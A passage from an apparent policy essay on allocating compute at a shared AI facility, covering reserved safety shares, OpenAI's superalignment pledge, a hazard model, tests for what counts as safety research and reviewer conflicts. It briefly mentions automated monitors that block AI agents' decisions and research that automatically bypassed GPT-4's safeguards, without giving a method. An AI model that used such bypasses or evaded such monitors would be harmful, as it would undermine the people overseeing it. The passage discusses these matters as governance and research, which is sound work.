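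These gains depend on the untested assumption that a person ranking a summary is about as accurate as one reviewing a full paper. This may be nearly true for telescope proposals, which are already short. It seems less likely for a training experiment whose value depends on details of the method. Authors whose papers are eliminated early would also get no written review, and new safety groups might need those comments most.

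### A lottery for the middle

If panels can't reliably rank the proposals in the middle, a random draw could choose among them. Tremblay proposes that reviewers grade proposals at home as usual. The facility would reject the few that nearly everyone graded poorly and provisionally accept the few that nearly everyone graded well. The panel would meet for a few hours to check both groups, and the draw would decide the rest.

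There is a good case for a random draw. It doesn't favor men, famous institutions or fluent English, and it gives speculative and unglamorous projects a chance. It would shorten the meetings in which one persuasive or tired presenter can decide the outcome. It also makes the role of luck explicit, so a team that loses needn't conclude that its idea was worse than the winner's.

Tremblay acknowledges that random selection has drawbacks. Proposals would only need to be good enough to enter the draw, so applicants might write them less carefully or ask for more time than they need. Applicants would also improve their chances by submitting many proposals, which STScI is trying to discourage. A telescope also has to balance targets, instruments and project lengths, and correcting the draw for all of these could require a panel again. Random selection might also be illegal in the United States.

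At a crowded facility, the number of proposals in the draw matters more than any of this. Imagine 100 proposals of equal size and enough time for eight. If the panel accepts three, rejects 20 and draws five winners from the other 77, about two of those five will come from the lower half of the panel's ranking. Patat's results show that panels are close to guessing when they compare similarly ranked proposals in the middle, but that a panel of six can usually tell a proposal in the top quarter from one in the bottom half. They don't support so wide a draw. A better version would accept the top four and draw another four from the next 12, whose grades differ by less than the panel's typical error. The ALS synchrotron already does this on the smallest scale by using a lottery to break ties.

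A narrow draw would save little labour, because teams would still have to write full proposals and reviewers would still have to grade them. An AI facility would also need to limit entries per organisation, because a large capability laboratory could write many more acceptable proposals than a safety group of five people. Even with that limit, if capability projects made up nine tenths of the entries, they would win about nine tenths of the places, because each entry would have an equal chance.

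## Reserved shares and who is protected by them

Peer reviewers rank the projects within a pool of time, but somebody else usually decides how big the pool is. For a small field, the size of the pool matters more than the ranking. If safety research gets 5 percent of a facility's chips, even a perfect panel can only decide how to divide that 5 percent among safety teams. Whether peer-reviewed facilities protect weaker users from stronger ones therefore depends mostly on the people who set the pools, such as funders, directors and those who write a facility's charter.

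The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, separates the assessment of proposals from the division of time among programmes. According to the laboratory's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs*, peer review panels assess the proposals in each programme, while a different committee, with a representative from every programme, recommends how much time each programme should get. The facility's director then draws up a yearly plan, which needs the agreement of the laboratory's director. The laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling* describes how the user office gives each programme blocks of time, which the programme then fills with experiments. An excellent basic-science proposal can therefore displace another in the same programme, but it can hardly increase the programme's total time.

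### A floor of 20 percent

Suppose a shared AI facility has 1,000,000 accelerator-hours to allocate. Capability groups request 4,500,000 hours and safety groups request 500,000. The facility could divide the hours in proportion to requests, as Webb's institute does between fields, or promise safety research at least 20 percent.

| Rule | Capability groups request | Safety gets | Safety requests met | Capability requests met |
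|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to requests | 4,500,000 | 100,000 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| In proportion to requests | 9,000,000 | about 52,600 | 10.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 20 percent floor | 4,500,000 | 200,000 | 40 percent | 17.8 percent |
| 20 percent floor | 9,000,000 | 200,000 | 40 percent | 8.9 percent |

When capability groups double their requests, safety groups lose nearly half of their hours under the proportional rule, even though they have done nothing differently. The floor prevents this. Capability groups lose fairly little at first, since the share of their requests that the facility can meet falls only from 20 to 17.8 percent. However, a capability team could more than double its chances by presenting its project as safety research.

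The 20 percent should be a minimum, with safety groups receiving their proportional share whenever it is larger. If they requested 3,000,000 hours and capability groups requested 4,500,000, the proportional rule would give safety groups 40 percent, while a fixed quota would limit them to 20 percent.

It's less obvious what to do if the floor is too high. Suppose the panel finds that good safety projects need only 120,000 of the 200,000 hours. The facility could spend the other 80,000 on weaker safety projects, but that would waste chips and make the floor hard to defend. It could give them to the capability groups, which probably have good projects waiting. But then the panel's bar for safety projects would determine the real size of the safety pool, and every 20,000-hour safety project it rejected would give the capability groups 20,000 more hours. Capability researchers on the panel would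 have a reason to set that bar high, as would facility managers who wanted the hours for a training run.

The facility could lend the unused hours to capability groups, since idle chip time can't be saved for later. Those groups would use the 80,000 hours now, and the safety pool would get 280,000 the following year. The facility could reasonably cap the loan at a year or two of unused hours, because a larger one would be difficult to return. Some of the surplus could also go to work that needs no winning proposal, such as running standard safety tests on each new model.

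The Omega laser in Rochester, New York, normally reserves time for a programme for users from universities and business. According to the Laboratory for Laser Energetics, which runs Omega, this programme had no new projects in the 2019 fiscal year because its call for proposals was postponed. Some of its time went to basic science by the national laboratories, and some to the fusion and high-energy-density programmes. The outside users therefore lost this time without any review of their ideas. A safety pool would need protection against the same thing, for instance a rule that reserved hours count as surplus only after a round has taken place.

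### Guaranteed time on the Webb telescope

Some of Webb's early observing time was awarded without open competition. STScI's *JWST Guaranteed Time Observations (GTO) Program Details Released* (2017) describes it as a reward for the scientists who helped develop the telescope. NASA's *Policy 9* (2010) fixed the amounts about 12 years before Webb began observing. They totaled 4,020 hours, including 900 hours each for the teams behind two of the main instruments and 110 hours each for six scientists with a broader role.

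NASA also limited how much of this time the teams could use in each cycle. In the first cycle, guaranteed time had to make up between 25 and 49 percent of the combined hours available to guaranteed and open observers. The maximum fell to 33 percent in the second cycle and 10 percent in the third. If the totals broke these limits, the institute's director and a NASA scientist would settle the matter.

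The first limit would have let the teams use almost all their guaranteed time in the first cycle. Figures from Reid (2016) imply that a cycle has about 8,770 hours, of which the director may hold back a tenth. Forty-nine percent of the rest is nearly 3,900 hours. The teams took less than that. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), 6,000 hours, about two thirds of the cycle, were open to everyone. Guaranteed time and a set of early demonstration projects shared the remaining third.

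Other astronomers still had fewer hours to compete for. *Want to use the James Webb Space Telescope?* (Bartels, 2022) reports that they requested about 24,500 hours in that round, 4.1 times the 6,000 open hours. If all of the roughly 9,000 hours had been open, the ratio would have been about 2.7, although the guaranteed teams would then have added requests of their own.

The guaranteed teams also chose their targets early. Their proposals for the third cycle were due two months before the open call, according to STScI's *Cycle 3 Guaranteed Time Observations Call for Proposals*. STScI's *Cycle 3 GTO Proposal Submission Policies* states that the institute would resolve conflicts between these proposals before releasing the call. The privilege ended after that cycle, and STScI's *Programmatic Categories of JWST Science Observations* lists no guaranteed time for the fourth.

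Guaranteed time on Webb is strong evidence that a reserved share can survive heavy demand, but it protected the people who had built the telescope, who were hardly a weak group. The falling limit and the end date protected everyone else. Governments and chip suppliers that paid for a shared AI facility would probably ask for a similar reward, and Webb's schedule would be a good model because it rewards the builders and then releases the time. Safety groups would need a share with no end date, and they would have to get it without having paid for the facility.

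### Basic science at a weapons laboratory

NIF is a better test of how a weak user fares at a facility whose owner has other priorities. Its 192 laser beams compress and heat tiny targets, in some experiments enough to ignite fusion in hydrogen fuel. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Call For Facility Time Proposals*, the US National Nuclear Security Administration built NIF to support the country's nuclear weapons programme. NIF has four programmes. One of them, Discovery Science, is for basic science, such as recreating the conditions inside planets and stars. The others are for fusion, weapons science and other national security work.

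Discovery Science started small, with Herrmann (2015) counting 26 shots (firings of the laser at a target) across fiscal years 2010 to 2014. In 2015 alone the programme had 44 shots and about 8 percent of the facility's time. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility (NIF) FY2015 Facility Use Plan* attributes the additional days to a decision to support a continuing academic programme with a yearly call for proposals. Most of the facility's time still went to the missions. In fiscal year 2016, 311 of 417 shots were for high-energy-density science in support of the weapons mission or for progress toward ignition, according to the laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*.

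The basic-science share depends on the owner's budget. In its call for proposals for 2022, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) expected to award 15 days but warned that a significant cut to the fusion programme's budget could reduce this. The pandemic had already delayed some earlier awards into 2022, and the laboratory chose to honour them, which left less time for new applicants.

Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, reports that delayed funding for repairs has since led to damaged optics at the facility. Brunton, NIF's director, temporarily lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules and moved maintenance to midweek. Gatu Johnson (2026), in *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion*, told users to expect about 10 percent fewer shots across all programmes over four years. Discovery Science nominally gets 18 shots a year, and the facility was scheduling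 16 for fiscal year 2027, a cut of 11 percent. Basic science therefore seems to be losing about the same share of its shots as the facility as a whole.

The owner could have taken all the missing shots from Discovery Science, its least important programme, but apparently didn't, perhaps partly because the programme has a representative on the committee that recommends how to divide the shots. Users also elect a board that represents them to the director and keeps a public list of their requests, although the laboratory does not describe the board as having any power over the allocation.

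The reserved share offers limited protection because it doesn't include ignition shots, the most valuable kind. Gatu Johnson thinks basic science is highly unlikely to get its own ignition shots in the next few years, and advises users to look for ways to add their measurements to other programmes' experiments. Safety groups at an AI facility might similarly receive their full share of chip time without being able to run the newest model.

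The other reason is that an outsider can't easily tell whether the share has grown or shrunk. The published figures are 8 percent of facility time in 2015, 15 days in the call for 2022, and 18 shots a year in 2026. These can't be converted into one another because the number of shots per day varies with the experiment's complexity. The fall from 44 shots to 18 could partly reflect more demanding experiments or fewer shots overall, rather than a smaller share.

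These records support a limited version of the premise. Facilities can protect a weaker group for many years, even inside a weapons laboratory, but the protection comes from an owner who wants that group there. Peer reviewers then decide who within the group benefits.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI has already tried a reserved share for alignment research. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years. It called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

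The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received close to 20 percent. It got compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more chips between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

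Five of Kahn's sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Another said the problems had existed from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute, which would mean the share depended on his standing in the company.

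One source also said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or almost nothing until the last. If the compute secured by July 2023 was 100 million accelerator-hours a year, and OpenAI's total then doubled every year, 20 percent a year would give alignment 20 million hours annually. That would be 20 percent of OpenAI's total in the first year but only 2.5 percent in the fourth. At 5 percent a year, alignment would get 5 million hours annually, or about 0.6 percent of the total in the fourth year.

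OpenAI also came to describe its pledge more broadly. In a letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether the company would honour its promise to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. NDTV reports that the company said it would. Altman then described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". That could include work on the safety of current products, which the original announcement had described as additional to the new team's research.

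Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's public statement supports them, so there is good evidence that the team was short of compute. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written, because other teams' work may count towards it and the four years run until July 2027. Nobody outside the company can check without published accounts of its compute use.

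### What makes a share hold

OpenAI's pledge lacked nearly everything that has made shares at public facilities dependable. A safety share at a shared AI facility would need at least the following:

1. A fixed denominator. The charter should say what the 20 percent is a percentage of, for example all accelerator-hours delivered in each quarter, including those used for training. Otherwise managers could shrink the share by training more, or postpone it until December.

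2. Priority in the queue. Hours are worth little to a team whose jobs never start. When safety projects have received less than their share, their jobs should run before others. Since a large training run can't easily stop to make room, the facility would also have to keep some chips out of it from the beginning.

3. Published accounts. An AI facility should report each pool's share every year, as Oak Ridge does for Frontier, in a unit that stays the same. It should also publish how many hours safety teams requested and how many it took back.

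4. An appeal. An appeal limited to procedural errors, like INCITE's, would be too narrow. Safety groups would also need to be able to challenge the treatment of the whole pool, for instance if managers counted product testing toward it. As in NASA's policy for Webb, the charter should name the people who decide, and at least one of them should come from outside the facility.

5. Someone able to enforce it. The Department of Energy pays for Frontier, so Oak Ridge has good reason to respect the department's division. The governments behind an AI facility could hold back part of its budget until an auditor confirmed that safety research had received its hours. They could also give a separate safety director control over a block of chips, so that managers would have to ask before borrowing them.

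Enforcement is probably the hardest of these to secure. The governments that pay for a frontier facility would often want the next model soon, so they may be willing to overlook a shortfall. Separate control of the chips would depend less on their goodwill, but the chips would sit idle more when safety projects are delayed.

### Who should give up the compute

A larger share for safety must come out of another group's share. In the worked example it came from capability groups, but a facility that also served paying customers could take it from those customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare these two sources.

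The model has one AI lab, which divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. It covers a period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts. A regulator tries to make a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible. It faces two limits, one on how much service customers lose and one on how far any step in capability may fall behind schedule. The risk at any moment, called the hazard, is

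$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

$F$ is the level of capability. The term $h(F)$ is the risk of having a model at that level for another month, and $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the risk from making models more capable, which depends on the speed of progress $\dot F$. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of risk in the same proportion. If the total hazard over the period is $H$, the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$.

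Gan takes the main risk judgments from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a 25 percent floor for safety research. In the starting scenario, capability research has 50 percent of the compute, safety has 5 percent and customers have 45 percent. Total compute doubles every six months for 18 months. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and Gan also runs the model with 25 percent.

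In the main comparison, customers may lose the equivalent of about 2.1 months of normal service over the period. If the shares stay constant, this is enough to raise safety research's share from 5 to almost 15 percent, while customers' share falls to about 35 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early works better because knowledge gained early reduces all the risk that follows. With this timing, the scenario's probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the milder version. In both versions, the policy removes a little under half of the total hazard. The model produces that reduction, but the high probabilities that remain mostly reflect its starting assumptions.

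Taking compute from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. It therefore removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the same amount of compute from customers. But each percentage point taken also delays the end of the period by about 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for the finished models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need.

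The source that removes more hazard per unit of lost service therefore depends on what happens to those chips. If customers can use all of them, and so end up with 95 percent of the compute, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 per unit and taking it from research removes 0.062. If customers stay at 45 percent, the figure for research rises to 0.111, which is higher than the figure for customers. The two are equal when customers end up with 63.5 percent.

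The answer also depends on how compute is divided at the start. Gan notes that in one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, when capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of the compute, taking the safety share from it causes the smaller loss, even if customers can use every chip it frees. A shared facility built mainly for research would probably exceed that threshold, so the model gives some support to taking the safety share from training runs and capability projects.

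The result depends on how productive safety research is. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would remove less hazard than taking the same compute from customers, because the lab would spend more months with dangerous models while learning little. The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. This seems optimistic, although adding later danger hardly changes which source of compute is cheaper. Finally, Gan assumes that the lab obeys the regulator, and that others can observe how it uses its compute and enforce the division. OpenAI's experience suggests that this is a lot to assume.

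A charter has to set its safety share before anyone knows how well safety research will work. Gan finds that committing to constant shares in advance loses little across the cases tested, except when safety work also makes models more capable (capability spillover). Spillover changes how much service customers lose under a given division of compute, and therefore which divisions are feasible for the regulator. In the model, it would also bring dangerous capabilities forward, leaving less time to accumulate safety knowledge before they arrive. An extra hour of compute for safety work with spillover would then provide less protection than an hour for safety work without it, even if the accounts recorded that safety research had received its full 20 percent.

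## What counts as safety research, and who should judge it

A reserved share gives every team a reason to call its work safety research. In the earlier example, the 20 percent floor gave safety groups 40 percent of the hours they requested, compared with 17.8 percent for capability groups. Suppose capability teams relabel 500,000 of the 4,500,000 hours they want as safety research. Requests to the safety pool double to 1,000,000 hours, while the pool stays at 200,000. If the panel can't tell the projects apart, the original safety groups get 100,000 hours, the same as they would have got with no floor. Both pools now meet 20 percent of requests, so nobody gains by relabelling more.

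A team can relabel its work as safety research without being dishonest. Much AI research makes models both safer and more capable, and a team that needs compute hours will naturally write about the safety benefits. The facility therefore needs a definition of safety research that can sort such projects, and reviewers who can apply it and don't stand to gain from the decision.

### Three tests

The simplest test is the project's stated purpose. A panel can apply it in minutes, but anyone who writes well can pass it.

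A stricter test is whether the results would probably reduce the risk of serious harm. This excludes work that has little to do with safety, however sincere the team is. It still lets in a lot of capability research, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. But it could also do more damage if someone misused it, so the net effect is often unclear.

The third test compares a method's effect on safety with its effect on capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that safety researchers should improve safety relative to capability, since plenty of other people already work on capability. It says they should also measure whether their method raises scores on general tasks, such as recognising images or playing video games. A method that catches more dangerous requests and leaves those scores unchanged passes the test, but a larger model that catches more of them because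 it is more capable overall fails.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks make this distinction. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 100 percent, and the researchers counted anything below 40 percent as low.

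Two benchmarks of how well a model's answers match human preferences had correlations with capability of 78.7 and 62.1 percent. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so these supposed measures of alignment were about as closely tied to capability as an ordinary capability test. A company could raise its score on them by training a bigger model and then report progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

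The study shows what the benchmarks measure, which isn't quite the same as what a research project will do, and the models it covers are now old. But Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would turn out to be independent of capability, and they think plausible verbal arguments are a poor guide. That should worry any review panel that reads proposals, because it has little else to go on. For projects that need a lot of compute, the facility could give a small award first, have the team measure the effect on both safety and capability, and then decide about the rest.

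### Four hard cases

Only the entry for human feedback in this table has measurements behind it. The others are judgements about a typical project.

| Type of work | Stated purpose | Effect on risk | Effect on risk relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Passes | Passes if it helps people find or fix faults | Usually passes |
| Training from human feedback | Often passes | Mixed | Often fails |
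| Automated monitoring | Passes | Passes | Usually passes |
| AI that does alignment research | Passes | Depends on whether people can trust its results | Unclear, and could easily fail |

Interpretability research can reveal a model's hidden goal or why its training is inefficient, so the panel could ask what the team will do with an explanation. A plan to test whether the explanation predicts deception is safety research, but a plan to use it to redesign the model for better performance belongs in the general queue.

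In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This can make the model refuse harmful requests. But people also prefer clever answers, so the training makes the model more useful in general. This fits the correlations that Ren and colleagues found. A project on how to stop models from flattering their raters has a much better claim to reserved hours than one that only collects more ratings.

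Automated monitoring uses AI to watch what other AI systems do, and research on monitors can be hard to separate from running them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from Anthropic, says that in August 2026 the company's real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. A separate system checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. Monitoring on this scale is necessary, but it grows with the use of the models and could use up a safety pool without producing any new knowledge. A facility should pay for it as a running cost and keep the pool for research on better monitors.

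The hardest case is a model that does alignment research itself. Capability research also requires designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, so a team that trains a better automated alignment researcher has probably trained a better capability researcher too. If Gan's model is right, this spillover would make each safety hour less protective. It would be reasonable to make training an automated alignment researcher compete with other capability projects, but to let teams use reserved hours to apply an existing one to an alignment problem.

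### Anthropic's 6 percent

Companies already have to decide what counts as safety research when they report their own safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that frontier companies disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they allocate compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute. The estimate covers July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

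Gan points out that it rests on best-effort labels for that single week. Anthropic says in the registration statement for its stock-market listing that it plans and assesses its compute as a whole rather than by individual workload, so it doesn't seem to keep the kind of accounts an auditor would want.

Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. IT之家 reports that it excludes work that advances both safety and capability, and the compute for safety classifiers, which screen the use of Anthropic's models. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage understates the effort. That is a fair point about effort, but a facility that allocates compute has to measure how much compute the research uses.

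How mixed work is counted could matter more than anything else. If another 10 percent of research compute served both purposes, counting it would raise the figure from 6 to 16 percent without any change in the research. The figure also depends on whether it is a share of research compute or of all compute. If research took 70 percent of a company's compute, 6 percent of research compute would be 4.2 percent of the total, so the company would meet a 5 percent floor on research compute but not on all compute.

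*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what proper accounts of compute use might look like. A company would log every job with its owner, chips, code and data, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Any job that advances capability would count as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

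Their rule works well for its purpose, limiting capability research, but it is too strict for deciding who may use a safety pool. It would exclude much of the research that safety groups most want to do on frontier models. Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases, and they list misclassified capability work among the problems that worry them most, since it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed a 5 percent floor.

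### Checking publication instead of purpose

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a rule that would make most of this sorting unnecessary. The US government would require each frontier company to spend a minimum share of its compute on transparent safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published the work, and wouldn't need to decide whether it was about safety.

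The reasoning is that a regulator can't reliably separate safety from capability research, because the company knows far more about each project and most projects mix the two. Publication gives the company a reason to run capability projects on its other chips, because if it used the transparent share, it would pay for all the compute and then give the results to its competitors.

The scheme would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies ended up spending all of it on capability. Companies would have to publish the results of every job and, by default, the code. Regulators could approve exceptions in advance, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture. A researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to the auditors case by case, but the auditors would have instructions to make sure that any capability progress was published. They would see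 the complete, unredacted records. The minimum could rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress.

A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. This would suit a company that didn't want to expose its own code. Nonprofits with no frontier product to improve would also have less reason to pass off capability research as safety research. However, a company could still choose the nonprofits least likely to embarrass it.

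The AI Futures Project says it is unsure about the details, which it worked out in about a week. More openness makes the rule easier to enforce, but the project's main worry is that a company forced to publish everything would keep its best code and methods out of the safety experiments, making the results less relevant to the models that matter. It considers another version competitive with this one. In that version, auditors do judge whether the compute went to safety research, and they also estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The minimum would depend on that gain.

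It also expects spillover to continue. In its projection, customers get 70 percent of compute, transparent safety research 25 percent and capability research 5 percent. It assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as another 5 percent spent directly on capability research. An hour of safety compute would then advance capability only a fifth as much as an hour of capability research, but the total would double the effective amount of capability research.

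The incentive would work well on some users of a shared facility and badly on others. A company would hesitate to publish a valuable training method, but an academic who studies capability would gladly publish one, since publications advance careers. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, all project results from the American programme must be open and publishable, and synchrotrons give free beam time on similar terms. Those conditions keep out secret commercial work but not ordinary research in any particular field. The facility's own training team might not mind publishing either, because it would have the chips to exploit a published method before most rivals could.

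A publication rule would therefore be a useful addition to a safety test but a poor replacement for one. Another useful addition would be a rule from a different British grant programme, the Challenge Fund, for which the AI Security Institute asks for research that would not happen without its money. Applied to compute, this rule would exclude a company that wanted reserved hours for safety tests it had to run anyway before selling a model.

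### Two programmes that already choose

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has run the largest test so far of whether reviewers can select alignment proposals. Its Alignment Project opened in July 2025, and *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in 13 applications and more than half of the shortlist.

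Applicants first wrote a short outline of at most about 1,200 words. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions, and set out five criteria:

1. relevance to the programme's research priorities
2. feasibility
3. innovation
4. practical use of the results
5. the team's ability to deliver

The shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an assigned research sponsor. A panel independent of those sponsors assessed the proposals.

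None of the five criteria covers whether a project would advance capability, and one of the 60 winners might do so. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are developing an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) with more predictable results. They hope to use it to steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance. The project passes the test of purpose and may well reduce risk, but it would count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's rule. This hardly matters for a grant of at most £1 million, but it would if the team asked for a large part of a frontier facility's safety pool.

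Under the innovation criterion, proposals should offer more than incremental improvements to existing work, which counts against a team that wants to repeat a known test on a new model. The outline also names the applicants and lists their best earlier work, so newcomers lack the protection that anonymous review offers them at Hubble.

The money came from governments, charities and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21 percent of the £27 million total. Under the guidance, each funder can score applications by its own criteria. One advantage is that a project one funder dislikes may appeal to another. The arrangement also gives AI companies a formal way to influence which alignment research goes ahead, although there is no evidence that any of them used it to block a critic.

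The UK government listed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, later won a grant. This shows how hard it is to find prominent advisers with no connection to the applicants. It isn't proof of favouritism, because under the guidance the panel and the funders decide the awards, rather than the board.

The government also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. If an accelerator-hour cost £2, that would buy 2.5 million hours, which is slightly less than one average INCITE award on Frontier, or about 42,000 hours for each of the 60 projects. The programme thus tested how well reviewers could choose many small projects, but a frontier facility would also have to choose a few very large ones. The institute had planned to take new applications in the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The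 Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, offers free compute for research on the safety of machine learning. Its *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips, with staff to help users. If the chips ran constantly, they would supply about 2.2 million accelerator-hours a year. Applicants can choose from a long list of safety topics or justify another one, which is close to a test of stated purpose.

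The cluster has supported influential work. One team found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another built a simple lie detector for language models, and a study of trustworthiness in GPT models won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023. Other papers on the centre's list are harder to classify. One shows that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A, which is equally useful for judging how far to trust a model and for building a better one. Others are about detecting Android malware and software flaws, which is security research but has little to do with whether an AI system pursues the right goals. Such a broad scope matters little for a cluster this small, but with a quarter of a frontier facility it would let in a great deal of capability research.

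The centre has also had to restrict who may apply. An earlier form, the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, described the cluster as primarily a resource for professors because capacity was limited. The centre now accepts new outside applications only from researchers with a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a charity that also helps to fund the Alignment Project. This saves the centre from repeating Schmidt Sciences' review. But a group that Schmidt Sciences turns down for a grant also loses its chance of access to the cluster, and one organisation's preferences then shape several programmes.

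### Who the peers would be

Facility staff would lose chips to the projects they approved, so they should leave the ranking to others.

Capability researchers from rival groups have a similar conflict of interest, but they may be the best people to say whether they would use a project's results to train a stronger model. They would have less reason to say yes too often if the facility only lent them unused safety hours. Their answer should still be only advisory.

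Researchers in other alignment groups can understand the proposals, but they also compete for the same compute. Astronomers manage this conflict with rules and a large number of reviewers, but a small field has fewer people available. Suppose the facility receives 500 proposals and wants six reviews of each. If 300 people could judge them competently and 200 of those belong to teams that have applied, the remaining 100 would have to write 30 reviews each. That workload is manageable, at less than half that of an ESO panelist. Independence is the bigger problem, because many of those 100 would have trained or employed applicants, or published with them.

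Academics from neighbouring fields would add to the pool of reviewers. The Alignment Project funded mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, who could judge work like their own. They would be less able to tell whether an experiment on a frontier model had already failed inside a company, or whether its result would help train models. Some also depend on AI companies for grants or access.

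Government institutes employ people who know frontier models. The AI Security Institute says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models. But its Alignment Project relies on money from the companies. The governments that own such institutes might also own the shared facility and want the facility's next model soon. An institute would probably apply for compute itself, and it should not judge a round in which it competes.

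Independent nonprofits could also act as judges. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. But readers couldn't check the reasoning, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. Reviewers at a shared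 facility would need at least the same right to disclose that managers had removed evidence, and preferably a right of access that didn't depend on an invitation.

Even reviewers with no conflicts of interest would disagree about which research matters. Ren and colleagues describe the dispute over training models to satisfy human preferences. Supporters argue that a very capable system could follow an instruction literally and ignore something its users care about, so researchers must learn to give it the right goals. Critics reply that people prefer smarter systems, so the work mostly amounts to making systems smarter. A panel of supporters would fund very different projects from a panel of critics, and adding reviewers who share the panel's opinion wouldn't help. The facility should choose panelists from several schools of thought, publish which school each belongs to, and occasionally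 let a strong minority fund a project.

It should also decide whether a project is safety research separately from ranking its merit, much as synchrotrons review hazards separately from scientific merit. A small eligibility panel, advised by capability researchers, could apply the relative test to every project above a certain size and leave small projects to the test of purpose. Other researchers could check its decisions. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of a safety pool's hours went to mislabelled projects, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96 percent of the time. If a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45 percent. In either case, somebody would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

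## Access to models, which an award of compute does not settle

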